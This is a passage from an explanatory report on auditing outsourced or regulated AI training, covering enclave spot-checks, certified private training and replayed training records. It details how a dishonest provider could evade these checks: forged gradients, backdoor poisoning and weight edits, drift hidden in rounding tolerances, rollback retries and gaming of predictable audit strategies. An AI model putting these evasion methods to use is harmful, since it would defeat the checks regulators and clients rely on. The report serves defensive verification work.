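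1. The customer checks the enclave's quote and sends it a decryption key. The enclave decrypts the dataset, validates it and passes it to the GPU unencrypted. It also sets the starting weights.
2. At each step, the enclave sends the GPU random seeds. These fix the batch and any randomness inside the model, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.
3. The GPU runs the model on the batch, computes the gradient and returns it.
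4. The enclave clips the gradient, which means cutting any entry that is too large down to a set limit. It then updates the weights and saves a snapshot outside the enclave, with a code that reveals tampering.
5. The enclave decides at random whether to check the step. If so, it puts the step in a queue. When it reaches that step, it loads the earlier weights, regenerates the same randomness, recomputes the gradient and compares it with the GPU's.
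6. If no check has failed by the end, the enclave signs a hash that covers the final weights, a version number, the dataset and the customer's public key.

Clipping the gradient and updating the weights take little time compared with computing the gradient, so even a slow enclave can do both at every step. The enclave works through its queue of checks while training continues, so the GPU doesn't wait for them. Whoever controls the GPU can't choose a convenient batch, or find out whether the enclave will check a step until the GPU has returned that step's gradient.

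Like a Laminator training card, the signature covers the data and the finished model but no intermediate states.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and the enclave can check a product without recomputing it. The method comes from a 1977 paper by Rusins Freivalds. To test whether C = A × B, the enclave picks a random vector r and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r.

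Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 1), then B × r is (11, 15) and A × (B × r) is (41, 93), which equals C × r. If the GPU had reported 51 instead of 50, C × r would be (41, 94) and the enclave would detect the error. But if r were (1, 0), the zero would cancel the second column, which contains the error, and the enclave would miss it.

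Drawing the entries of r from a large set makes such luck rare. If the set has |S| values, a false product passes one check with probability at most 1/|S|, and k independent checks with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ. These bounds assume exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, so in practice the enclave has to tolerate small differences.

Multiplying two N × N matrices the ordinary way takes about N³ multiplications, whereas the check takes about 3N². When N is 1,000, the check needs three million multiplications instead of a billion. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues measured a much smaller saving in practice. The check made the enclave's recheck about 2.2 times as fast for VGG image-recognition networks and 1.2 times as fast for ResNet ones. It helped little on small images, which they attribute to the matrices being small. The enclave also has to do the rest of the step's work and read the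 GPU's results into its memory, and an enclave on their Intel chip had only about 92 megabytes of fast protected memory.

*Slalom* (Tramer and Boneh, 2019) had already paired an enclave with a GPU in this way for inference. The enclave can do part of each inference check in advance because a finished model's weights are fixed, but it can't do this in training, where the weights change at every step. *Efficient and privacy preserving integrity verification*, a later paper on federated learning, also uses the GPU for the linear operations in the enclave's rechecks, and reports a speed-up of more than 13 times over earlier systems that retrain a sample inside the enclave.

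### How many steps must the enclave check?

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues give a lower bound on the checking rate:

p_v > (1/B) × (log(1 − p_i) / log(1 − p_c) − 1)

Here B is the number of steps in the run, p_v is the probability that the enclave checks any given step, and p_c is the probability that the GPU has corrupted any given step. The integrity goal p_i is the customer's desired probability of catching an attacker, such as 0.999.

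The bound is the earlier spot-check formula, rearranged. About B × p_v checks all miss with probability (1 − p_c) raised to the power B × p_v, and setting this to at most 1 − p_i and taking logarithms gives the checking rate. (The −1 comes from rounding the number of checks up to a whole number.)

To have a 0.999 probability of detecting corruption in a run of 10,000 steps, the enclave must check about 7% of the steps if the GPU corrupts 1% of them, and about 69% if the GPU corrupts 0.1%. For a single corrupted step, the formula gives 691%, which is impossible.

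The formula is wrong for rare corruption because it treats every check as a fresh draw, as if the enclave could keep sampling forever. A simpler calculation avoids this by having the enclave check each step independently with probability p. If M steps are false, the enclave misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. For a given p, this depends only on the number of false steps, not on the length of the run.

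| False steps in a run of 10,000 | Checking rate from the formula | Checking rate with one coin per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 69% | 50% |
| 1 | Over 100% | 99.9% |

Either way, random rechecking saves less and less work as cheating gets rarer, because the enclave has to recheck more of the steps to catch it. Rechecking 7% of the steps saves about 93% of the work of rechecking them all, but rechecking half saves only 50%.

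One of the paper's examples is too optimistic for this reason. It considers an attacker who corrupts five steps in 100,000, and claims that checking about 10% of steps catches the attacker with a probability above 0.999 and gives a speed-up of about 22 times. With five corrupted steps, a 10% checking rate catches the attacker only 41% of the time. The claim would hold for a run of about 1.4 million steps with the same share of corrupted steps, because about 70 would be corrupted.

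### Why the enclave clips the gradients

Random checks would therefore be unlikely to catch an attacker who could do everything in one step. Without clipping, one step is enough to set the weights to any chosen values. Suppose the current weights are W and the enclave updates them to W − ηg, where g is the gradient that the GPU reports and η is the learning rate, a small number scaling each update. An operator who wants the weights to become W* can have the GPU report g = (W − W*)/η. The new weights are then exactly W*, regardless of the earlier training. *GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the work, describes this attack on the last update as quite simple.

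Clipping limits each entry of the gradient to between −c and c. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, c was 0.0005 and the learning rate started at 0.1. One step could move a weight by at most 0.00005, ignoring momentum, which carries part of each gradient into later steps. Moving a weight by 0.01 would take at least 200 false steps, and an enclave that checks 7% of steps would miss all 200 about once in two million attempts.

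Clipping limits each training step less directly when the optimiser is Adam, which rescales each gradient by the size of recent ones. The learning rate then does more to limit the size of a step. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues used Adam for two of their three datasets, with learning rates of 0.0001 or less.

They also tested whether clipping reduces accuracy when there is no attack. They trained 30 copies of an image network on CIFAR-10, using two learning rates and either no clipping or one of two tight limits. With a suitable learning rate, the clipped models were only slightly less accurate than the unclipped ones.

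### The backdoor experiments

The attacks used CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The attacker aimed to poison as few steps as possible. It trained honestly up to a chosen point, then began adding images with a trigger pattern to each batch. These images were labelled as the class the attacker wanted the model to output. Once the backdoor worked well enough, the attacker went back to honest training and resumed the attack only if the backdoor faded too far.

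The analysis covers 267 models in which the backdoor worked on at least 85% of triggered images while accuracy on clean images stayed high. Three choices affected how many steps the attacker had to poison:

- **The trigger.** A visible pattern over part of the image worked best. Triggers that changed the whole image, such as a photo filter, took many more steps to teach.
- **The timing.** Early in training the model keeps changing and soon loses the backdoor, and late in training the learning rate is too low to plant it. The best time was usually in between, although an early start worked well on the easy digits.
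- **The dose.** Poisoning more than half of the batch was effective, but going above 90% damaged the model.

Attacks at randomly chosen steps did not succeed. The researchers used the number of poisoned steps to calculate how often the enclave must recheck steps to keep the chance of missing an attack to at most one in a thousand. They conclude that training with these checks is 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside the enclave.

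That comparison uses a very slow baseline, an Intel enclave with little memory, so it doesn't measure how much slower the system is than ordinary GPU training. The attack was also fairly weak, because the GPU computed real gradients on poisoned images. An attacker who controls the GPU can report any numbers within the clipping limit, and a gradient designed to move the weights as far as possible towards a target might need fewer false steps.

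### Certifying private training on older GPUs

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, try attacks of that stronger kind. Their system certifies that a developer trained a model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result. A randomised training procedure A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

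Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. The usual method computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, averages them and adds random noise.

The noise makes models worse, which gives a developer a reason to cheat. One image network in the paper scored 92% on CIFAR-10 without privacy and 53% with ε set to 2. A company that had promised privacy to a regulator could get a much better product by secretly leaving out the noise.

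The system uses an AMD enclave and an ordinary GPU. The GPU computes the gradients for each example, shrinks them and sends the enclave only their average. The enclave keeps the official weights and optimiser state, and generates the noise. After receiving the average, it secretly decides whether to check the step, then releases the seed for that step's noise. The GPU uses the seed to make the same update to its own copy of the weights. The enclave withholds the seed until it has the average because a developer who knew the noise first could choose a false gradient to suit it. Sending a seed also saves the enclave from sending back the full weights.

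If every gradient has length at most C, so does their average. The enclave therefore rejects any submission whose length exceeds C by more than 0.01%, and it applies this test at every step, not only when it runs a full check. This limits the size of any single false step, as clipping does in GOAT.

Checks again run in the background. The enclave issues a certificate only after it has finished every check in the queue, and a failed check ends the run.

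### Three ways to steer the model

To measure what a cheating developer could gain, the researchers gave it a second model trained without noise. On each malicious step, the GPU submits a forged gradient that pulls the official weights towards a saved state of the second model. The three attacks differ only in the target:

- The current-checkpoint attack aims at the state that the second model reached at the same point in training, looking one step ahead.
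- The nearest-checkpoint attack aims at whichever saved state is closest to the official weights.
- The final-checkpoint attack always aims at the end of the second model's training.

The attacker computes each forged gradient by repeated optimisation, accounting for the optimiser's behaviour. It concentrates its malicious steps around the point in training where they have the most effect, which is about 20% of the way through for the RoBERTa language models and 10% for GPT-2.

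With ε at 2, the researchers tried 40, 50 and 60 malicious steps. At 50, the best of the three attacks gained less than one point on every task except classifying shopping records, where it gained about 2.3 points. They therefore chose 50 malicious steps as the threshold between cheating the system tolerates and cheating it must catch. On the language-model tasks, 50 steps are 0.33% to 0.89% of the run.

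If the enclave rechecks a random 10% of steps, it has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of catching a developer who cheats on 50 steps, but only a 65% chance of catching one who cheats on ten.

### When the enclave and the GPU disagree slightly

Even when the developer is honest, the GPU and the CPU enclave compute slightly different gradients because they round at different points. The enclave therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could exploit this by altering gradients too slightly for any check to flag. Over thousands of steps, these small changes could add up to a large one.

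The system measures the disagreement as a fraction of C and sorts it into three regions. The limits for the RoBERTa models are as follows.

| Region | Disagreement | Response to a checked step |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Up to 0.0016 | Accept, and add the disagreement to a running total. End the run if the total passes 0.088 |
| Ambiguous | Above 0.0016, but at most 0.01185 after the enclave recomputes the gradient at higher precision | Accept, and count the event. End the run after more than 25 such events |
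| Rejected | Above 0.01185 even at higher precision | End the run |

The running total and the count cover only the checked steps, about one in ten, so the disagreement over the whole run may be about ten times what they show. For RoBERTa, ten times the two limits comes to about 3.8 units, where one unit is a forged gradient of the maximum length C. Allowing for chance in which steps are checked raises this to 5.48 units. The chance that a developer exceeds that total and still gets a certificate is at most 5%. The corresponding totals are 9.50 for GPT-2 and 2.51 for the image network.

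In the researchers' tests, a unit of small pushes moved the model about as far as one full malicious step. The rounding tolerance therefore lets a cheat move the model about as far as two to ten malicious steps would. Without the ledgers, a push of 0.0016 on each of the 14,210 steps in one RoBERTa run would have added up to nearly 23 units.

The limits depend on the GPU and enclave, so a different GPU family needs new ones. Limits that are too tight make honest runs fail. Ge and colleagues aimed for at most one false alarm in a thousand runs. The one run they held out to test this came out far below that rate, but a single run is weak evidence about future ones.

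### What the checks cost

On the language-model tasks, checking 10% of steps made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower than ordinary private training on the same GPU. Training wholly inside the CPU enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU, a figure the researchers extrapolated from five steps per task.

An enclave that is eight or nine times slower than the GPU can recheck about one step in nine while the GPU trains, so it can almost keep up when checking 10% of the steps. Raising the rate to 15% raised the overhead to between 11.7% and 30.2%. For the image network, where the enclave was about 20 times slower, checking just 5% of the steps added 30.6% overhead. Checking 2% added 13%, but at that rate the enclave would have only a 64% chance of catching at least one of 50 malicious steps.

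These figures may not carry over to a large training run. The tests used one GPU alongside an enclave with 64 virtual processors and 512 gigabytes of memory. At the same ratio, a run on 10,000 GPUs would need 640,000 virtual processors. The language-model tests also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, so the gradients were small. Full training of a model with 7 billion weights would produce a gradient of about 28 gigabytes at every step, which the enclave would have to receive and use to update the weights.

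### Does rare tampering pay?

Both designs accept that a few false steps will probably go undetected, on the grounds that so few would have little effect. Ge and colleagues make clear that this is an experimental finding about particular attacks, and they describe the threshold of 50 as an empirical operating point.

The paper also tested 120 malicious steps out of 5,000 on CIFAR-10. The attacks gained almost nothing when ε was 2 or 4, but when ε was 8, which allows less noise, the final-checkpoint attack raised accuracy from 72% to 85%. An enclave checking 5% of steps would catch at least one of the 120 malicious steps 99.8% of the time, so this attack would probably fail. But the experiments behind the threshold used an ε of 2, so a regulator shouldn't assume that 50 malicious steps are harmless when the noise is weaker or, as in ordinary training, absent.

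The attacker's goal matters too. The three attacks try to make the model more accurate, but a malicious insider might instead want the model to reveal one person's record. In the worst case, the paper calculates, M malicious steps out of T multiply ε by about

√(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1)),

where N is the number of training examples. The researchers say that this factor can reach hundreds. For one of their own GPT-2 tasks, with 18,025 examples and 5,630 steps, the formula gives about 480 for a single malicious step and about 3,400 for 50. A privacy guarantee weakened that much is worthless to the person concerned.

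They reply that a developer who wants a better model has no reason to target one person. They also ran two membership-inference attacks, which try to guess whether a given record was in the training data. On one measure, where 0.5 is pure guessing, the attacks scored 0.50 to 0.52 against the tampered models, about the same as against the honest private models, and 0.62 against models without privacy. These results are good evidence about developers who cheat for accuracy but, as the researchers acknowledge, weak evidence about an attacker who sets out to expose someone.

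A regulator worried about backdoors is in a similar position. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested backdoors only on small image models, using gradients from poisoned batches. Ge and colleagues used optimised forgeries on language models, but didn't try to plant a backdoor. Someone would need to test optimised forgeries that plant backdoors in language models before a regulator could set a checking rate for a large one with much confidence.

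A different argument relies on incentives. Zhang and Muhr, in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems*, conclude that a few tests are enough to keep economically rational workers honest. Under a regulator, a developer caught cheating would lose the certificate and whatever it spent on the run. That could be a heavy penalty near the end of a long run, but only if the developer can't try again.

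A developer could use rollback to get false steps past the checks with little extra work. If a check fails, the developer could restore the state from before the false step and repeat it, and the enclave would again decide at random whether to check it. At a 10% checking rate, a developer trying to get 50 false steps accepted would expect only five or six failures along the way. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues leave rollback to other work. Ge and colleagues have the enclave store a permanent record of any failure, but only on machines that already have protection against rollback. A regulator should probably require that protection, because the detection probabilities mean very little without it.

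Both papers also assume that the enclave is secure. Someone with a stolen signing key could bypass the checks, but even a smaller leak could be enough, because a developer who can predict the coins can limit cheating to steps the enclave won't check. Ge and colleagues leave side channels out of their analysis, but their protocol limits this risk by drawing each coin from fresh randomness after the GPU has submitted its gradient. If the enclave instead chose all the steps in advance and kept the list in memory, a developer who read that list once could evade every check in the run.

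## Can training run at full speed and be replayed in an enclave later?

GOAT and the system of Ge and colleagues use an enclave throughout training, so the enclave has to keep pace with the GPU. AFTUNE, the system presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses no enclave during training. Ordinary GPUs train the model and save a record as they go, and an enclave later replays parts of that record when someone asks for a check.

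The intended setting is a client paying a cloud provider to fine-tune a proprietary model such as GPT or Gemini. The client supplies the data and settings but never sees the weights, so it has little chance of noticing if the provider cheats. For example, it might pay for three epochs over 100,000 examples and get one epoch over 50,000. In the regulator's case, the developer is the provider and the regulator is the client, except that the regulator doesn't supply the data.

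Training wholly inside a CPU enclave would make the record unnecessary, but it is far too slow. A job using ViT-Large, a fairly small image model, took 211 seconds in an enclave and 6.8 seconds on a GPU, an overhead of 3,000%. Most of that overhead probably comes from the CPU rather than the enclave. The larger models didn't fit in the enclave's 16 gigabytes of memory. A GPU with its own enclave would be a stronger alternative, but Jin and colleagues argue that accelerators support enclaves inconsistently and that extending the protection across a whole cluster is difficult.

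### One block of four layers and eight steps

A language model is a stack of layers. In each training step, each layer passes its outputs, called activations, up to the next layer. The program then measures the error at the top and passes gradients back down. AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a group of neighbouring layers during a group of consecutive steps.

Take layers 5 to 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, during steps 9 to 16. With 16 examples in a batch, these steps cover 128 examples. The provider saves:

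- the activations entering layer 5 and leaving layer 8 at each step;
- the gradients at the same two edges at each step;
- the weights and optimiser state of the four layers before step 9 and after step 16.

The provider saves nothing from inside the block, because anyone who has the values at its edges can recompute the rest. The block has 48 hashes, 32 for the activations and gradients and 16 for the weights and optimiser states. To hash a large array quickly, the GPU splits it into chunks of a few thousand numbers and hashes the chunks in parallel. The CPU then hashes the list of results. The provider sends the hashes to the client and keeps the arrays.

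If the client picks this block, the enclave replays it as follows.

1. It loads the four layers' weights and optimiser state from before step 9 and checks them against the client's hashes.
2. It loads the activations entering layer 5 at step 9, checks their hash, runs the four layers and compares the result with the recorded activations leaving layer 8.
3. It loads the gradient arriving from layer 9, checks its hash, works backwards through the four layers and compares the gradient passed down to layer 4 with the recorded one.
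4. It updates the weights using its own results, then does the same for steps 10 to 16.
5. It compares the weights and optimiser state it ends with against those the provider recorded after step 16.

Whatever the enclave loads must match its hash exactly. Whatever it recomputes only has to come close, to allow for rounding. If y is the recorded array and ŷ the recomputed one, the test is

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ,

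where τ is a small limit that depends on the number format. The client learns whether the block passed and nothing about the weights.

### Why checks on single blocks add up

The provider computed the hashes, so a matching hash shows only that the provider hasn't changed the record since. The record could have been false from the start. AFTUNE deals with this by making neighbouring blocks share the values at their boundaries. Layer 8's output activations are also layer 9's input, so the provider stores them once, under one hash. Likewise, the weights after step 16 are the starting weights for step 17.

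Suppose the provider secretly alters the weights of layers 5 to 8 after step 16. If it records the altered weights, a replay of the block covering steps 9 to 16 fails because it produces different weights. If it records the honest weights but continues training from the altered ones, a replay of the next block fails. The provider can change which block is false, but the record will still contain a false block.

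The same reasoning leads from any block back to something the client can trust. A block's inputs come from the block below, and so on down to the client's own data. Its gradients come from the block above, and so on up to the client's labels (the answers the model should learn to give). Its starting weights come from earlier steps, and so on back to the base model, whose hash the provider published before the contract. If every block passes, the final weights follow from the base model, the data and the agreed settings, within the rounding limit.

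A published hash shows that the provider used the same base model for everyone, but the provider could have planted a backdoor in the model before publishing the hash. In the regulator's case, someone also has to inspect the dataset, as with GOAT.

With sampling, some blocks go unchecked, and the replay of a neighbouring block relies on whatever they recorded. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this but conclude that the guarantee is the same as in ordinary audits of stored files. That seems too generous, because one false block changes every later step of training, whereas damage to one part of a stored file stays there. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a related system for outsourced fine-tuning, point out that each later step may still be computed correctly from the corrupted weights. The damage therefore spreads without increasing the number of blocks that would fail a check.

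### How many blocks a fraud has to touch

By the earlier spot-check arithmetic, a client who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of catching a provider who falsified 100 of them, and a 1% chance if the provider falsified only one. The client's chances depend on how many blocks the fraud must falsify. Jin and colleagues calculate this for a Llama run of 2,048 examples, which divides into about 140 blocks of four layers and eight steps each.

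| Fraud | Fewest false blocks | Blocks checked at random | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip half the steps | Half of all blocks | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skip a quarter of the steps | A quarter of all blocks | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replace every layer at one step | 9 | 20% | 87.3% |
| Replace 10% of the examples | 2 | 20% | 35.9% |
| Alter 20% of the weights | 2 | 30% | 51.4% |

A provider who cheats to save money has to skip a lot of work, which makes the cheating easy to catch. Sabotage is harder to catch because it requires falsifying much less of the training. GOAT uses clipping to limit how far the weights can move, but AFTUNE has no such limit, so a provider can falsify a single block and end it with any weights it likes.

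BadEdit and Concept-ROT are two known methods of planting a backdoor by editing weights directly. In tests on the Llama model, each edited four layers, which covered two blocks of two layers each. Both methods produced deviations far above normal rounding error, so replaying either block would expose the edit. But a client who checks a random 10% of the blocks would miss both about 81% of the time.

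If 20% of the weights are altered, halving the blocks to two layers raises the chance of detection from 51% to 76%, but it also slows training. Limiting how far the weights may move within any block would probably help more, but the enclave would then have to read the weights for every block instead of only a sample of blocks.

A provider could also hide small changes inside the rounding limit. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a working backdoor needed changes to the weights far larger than ordinary rounding error. However, they tested a single change, not small changes repeated over many blocks. Ge and colleagues guard against such repeated changes with a running total.

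### Do the hashes prove that training happened?

Commitments alone don't prove that training occurred, because a hash of invented numbers looks just like a hash of real activations. A provider who cuts training short or hands back the base model could fill the arrays with anything, hash them and send the client the right number of hashes on schedule. Jin and colleagues write of such a provider that "the existence of commitments already proves that training occurred", which is wrong if taken literally.

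Xia and colleagues say that a valid hash doesn't certify that a computation took place, and one of their tests demonstrates this. On a tiny model, a cheating provider committed to a made-up update for one of 20 steps without computing any gradient, and the commitment was accepted like the others. The auditor found the fraud only because a random draw of three steps included the false one.

The hashes only commit the provider to its account of the training before the client picks which blocks to replay. The replay provides the evidence that training happened. Jin and colleagues rightly recommend checking a few random blocks to catch this kind of cheating. As the table shows, about seven blocks are enough to expose a provider who skipped half the steps.

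### Should the client check the input blocks first?

To detect backdoors and poisoned data, they recommend checking only the input blocks, which contain the model's first layers, because the training data enters there. In the Llama example, this strategy has a 97.8% chance of catching a provider who replaces 10% of the training examples, compared with 35.9% when the client spreads twice as many checks over the whole run.

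The run has only 16 input blocks, and the fraud falsifies two of them. The 97.8% figure makes sense only if the client checks about 14 of those 16, a number equal to 10% of all blocks in the run. If it checked 10% of the input blocks, one or two, it would catch the provider between 13% and 24% of the time. The strategy saves more checking when the poisoned examples are spread over a longer run. An attack from earlier research used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would fill at least 22 input blocks of four steps each. Checking a random tenth of the input blocks would catch that attack 90% of the time.

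The advice works against a provider who swaps examples as they enter the model. It doesn't cover labels, which enter at the top of the model, or backdoors like BadEdit, which in the researchers' test sat in the fifth and sixth groups of layers. A provider who expected input checks could also run the honest examples through the first block, so that it passed, and substitute activations from poisoned examples in the second. Jin and colleagues answer that the provider can't know the client's strategy, but a provider can guess that the client will follow the one the system's designers recommend.

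Xia and colleagues tested how well targeted checks work when the client guesses the cheat correctly and when it doesn't. Their auditor ranks steps by how unusual the reported loss and weight changes look, and draws most of its checks from the top 15%. In 200-step runs, a provider quadrupled the learning rate at five steps. The top 15% always contained three of those five, so the auditor needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of picking at least one, compared with 74 when choosing purely at random. When the provider skipped five updates instead, the top 15% contained at most one of them, and in two runs out of three the auditor needed 92 checks. A client using AFTUNE would probably do best to use some checks on the inputs and scatter the rest over the whole run.

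The client should also wait until training has finished to start the replay. If the replay starts earlier, the provider can watch when the enclave runs and which blocks it loads, then cheat later in training where checks seem rare.

### The cost of keeping records

Jin and colleagues report these costs for runs of 2,048 examples:

| Model | Layers × steps in a block | Added training time | Stored records | Time to check one block |
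|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Training doesn't quite run at full speed, mainly because it has to pause while the GPU computes hashes. The figures are for SGD, a simple optimiser. With AdamW, a common choice for language models, the provider has to save and hash more optimiser state. For Llama with blocks of four layers and eight steps, AdamW raised the overhead from 21% to 33%, the storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes and the checking time from 48 to 83 seconds. The GPU didn't have enough memory to train Qwen3-14B with AdamW.

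In the Llama example, the run took the GPU 76 seconds with recording on, and one enclave would need nearly two hours to check every block. Checking a tenth of the blocks takes about 11 minutes. Several enclaves can share the work because the blocks don't depend on one another during replay.

Storage may be the harder limit, because it grows with the length of the run. At 146 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, three epochs over 100,000 examples would produce about 21 terabytes of records. Most of this is activations and gradients, so LoRA fine-tuning still needed about 115 gigabytes for Llama, even though its matrices are small.

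Pretraining, where a model first learns from a huge body of text, would need far more storage. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 4,096 two-byte numbers at every layer edge, and AFTUNE saves both activations and gradients at about ten edges. That is about 160 kilobytes per token, or 160 petabytes for a trillion tokens.

A provider can save space by deleting arrays and recreating them when the client asks. AFTUNE already does this with weights. By default, it saves them only once every eight groups of steps. To prepare a block, the provider reruns the training between saves, which took up to 15 seconds in the Llama example. The rerun has to reproduce every bit, or the hashes won't match.

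### What the client still has to trust

The hashes come from the provider's GPUs, so they don't depend on any particular enclave. If the client later doubts the enclave used for the first audit, it can repeat the audit in another vendor's enclave, as long as the records survive. AFTUNE also avoids GOAT's rollback problem, because the client already holds the hashes and the provider can't withdraw them.

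During each audit, however, the client has to trust the enclave doing the replay. The provider hosts that enclave and, with a stolen signing key, could report a pass without replaying anything. The client can't check the result because it doesn't have the weights.

The client also depends on the provider to keep the records. If the client chooses a block that the provider knows is false, the provider could claim that a disk failed. The auditor in *ReplayAudit* therefore treats missing records as a failed check. A contract would need to do the same and say how long the provider must keep the records, even though an honest provider that lost a disk would then be treated like a dishonest one.

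Because the client never receives the weights, it also needs evidence that the provider is serving the model that came out of training. AFTUNE can record hashes for individual answers, which made Llama's responses 4% to 14% slower. But rounding error in the 16-bit format used for training was large enough to hide changes that altered the model's answer, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit numbers for these checks.

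A client that can see the weights doesn't need the enclave. In Xia and colleagues' system, the provider hands over the chosen checkpoints and batches, and the auditor replays those steps on the same type of GPU. The auditor runs the whole model, so nobody has to store activations. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor drew ten of 100 steps to check. It rejected the run on the eighth check, because the provider had reported no change in the weights but the replay showed a change. Training took about six minutes and the audit about two and a half.

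Replaying from the last checkpoint also covers the steps between that checkpoint and the chosen step. With five false steps among 200 and ten random draws, this raises the chance of covering a false step from 23% to 55%. AFTUNE doesn't get this benefit when the provider recreates missing weights, because the enclave receives only the result. The auditor's replay has to match exactly, and making that possible slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

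Anyone can check the training of Open-1B, a small language model, without an enclave or a chosen auditor. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), the developers published the whole dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, which is enough to rerun any part of the training on an ordinary computer. Nobody has to trust the developers to keep the records, because others can hold copies. But exact reproducibility made the main calculations several times slower, and a developer that wants to keep its weights secret can't publish its checkpoints.

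## How can a replay match when hardware rounds differently?

AFTUNE and the system of Ge and colleagues both accept small mismatches in a replay, because two computers can round differently even when both correctly run the same code on the same weights and data. An auditor can either allow for these differences or try to remove them.

### Why the order of a sum matters

AI training usually uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

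Real number formats keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example 10.02 + 13.162813186645508 + 0.2. Stored in 16 bits, the result is 23.390625. Swapping the last two numbers makes it 23.375.

Training consists largely of long sums, since every entry in a matrix product is one. A GPU splits each sum among many threads and then combines the partial results, and a GPU with a different number of cores splits it differently. Software libraries choose between several versions of each operation, called kernels, so a new library version can change the order of addition. Some kernels let threads add to a shared total as they finish, so even the same GPU may not produce the same result twice. Spreading a run over four GPUs instead of two also changes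 the order.

*OPEN-1B* lists several causes besides order. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and some with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different platforms.

These differences grow because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A change in the last digit of one weight slightly alters the next gradient, which alters many more weights. When Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same seed and software, the distance between the models' weights kept increasing. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but make quite different predictions.

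Number formats with fewer digits can make this worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-weight language model across four GPUs instead of two. Before any training, this changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

An auditor with the same GPUs, software and layout as the developer can avoid most rounding differences. Many frameworks have a deterministic mode that makes a run repeat exactly on the same machine, and Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of only 2% for one training library, Megatron Core. But a regulator may not own a matching cluster, and an enclave that rechecks a GPU's work on a CPU never has matching hardware.

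### Accepting a small difference

The simple solution is to accept a replay that matches within a tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the recorded and replayed checkpoints by how far the weights moved during the segment. The segment passes if the result is small enough. This lets the developer use ordinary fast kernels and the auditor use almost any hardware.

A dishonest developer can use the same tolerance to alter the weights. Suppose the weights move 10 units in each segment and the tolerance is 1% of that distance. The developer can record a checkpoint 0.1 units away from the honest one, in any direction. The next replay starts from that false checkpoint, so the developer can add another 0.1 units. Over 1,000 segments, these changes could total 100 units, ten times the distance the weights move in an honest segment. A running total like the one Ge and colleagues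 use limits this drift but doesn't eliminate it.

Attackers have exploited loose tolerances in practice. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea of logging checkpoints so that someone else could replay the training between them. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) identified imprecise tolerance to noise as a weakness in such checks and presented a stronger attack that exploited it.

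A tolerance leaves less room for cheating when it covers less work. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operator, such as a matrix product, because the rounding error of one operation is much smaller and easier to predict than the error that builds up over many steps. If someone challenges a result, the parties narrow the dispute to one operator. According to Allen and colleagues, they settle it either with a theoretical bound on the rounding error or by having a committee rerun the operator and compare the difference with limits measured in advance. This is probably the best option for a developer that can't change its kernels, but it still accepts any result within the limits, including one that somebody chose deliberately.

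### Recording which way the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues wanted results from different GPUs to match exactly. In their method, the trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding can fail to make the two results match when a value is close to the point where rounding switches from down to up. Suppose both computers round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gets 7.4999 where the auditor's gets 7.5001. The trainer rounds to 7 and the auditor to 8. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs which way it rounded. In this example it logs "down", so the auditor also rounds down to 7.

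Copying the trainer's rounding direction for every value would sometimes create a mismatch. If the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, both would normally round to 7, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 6. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values far enough from the rounded result, and marks the rest "ignore".

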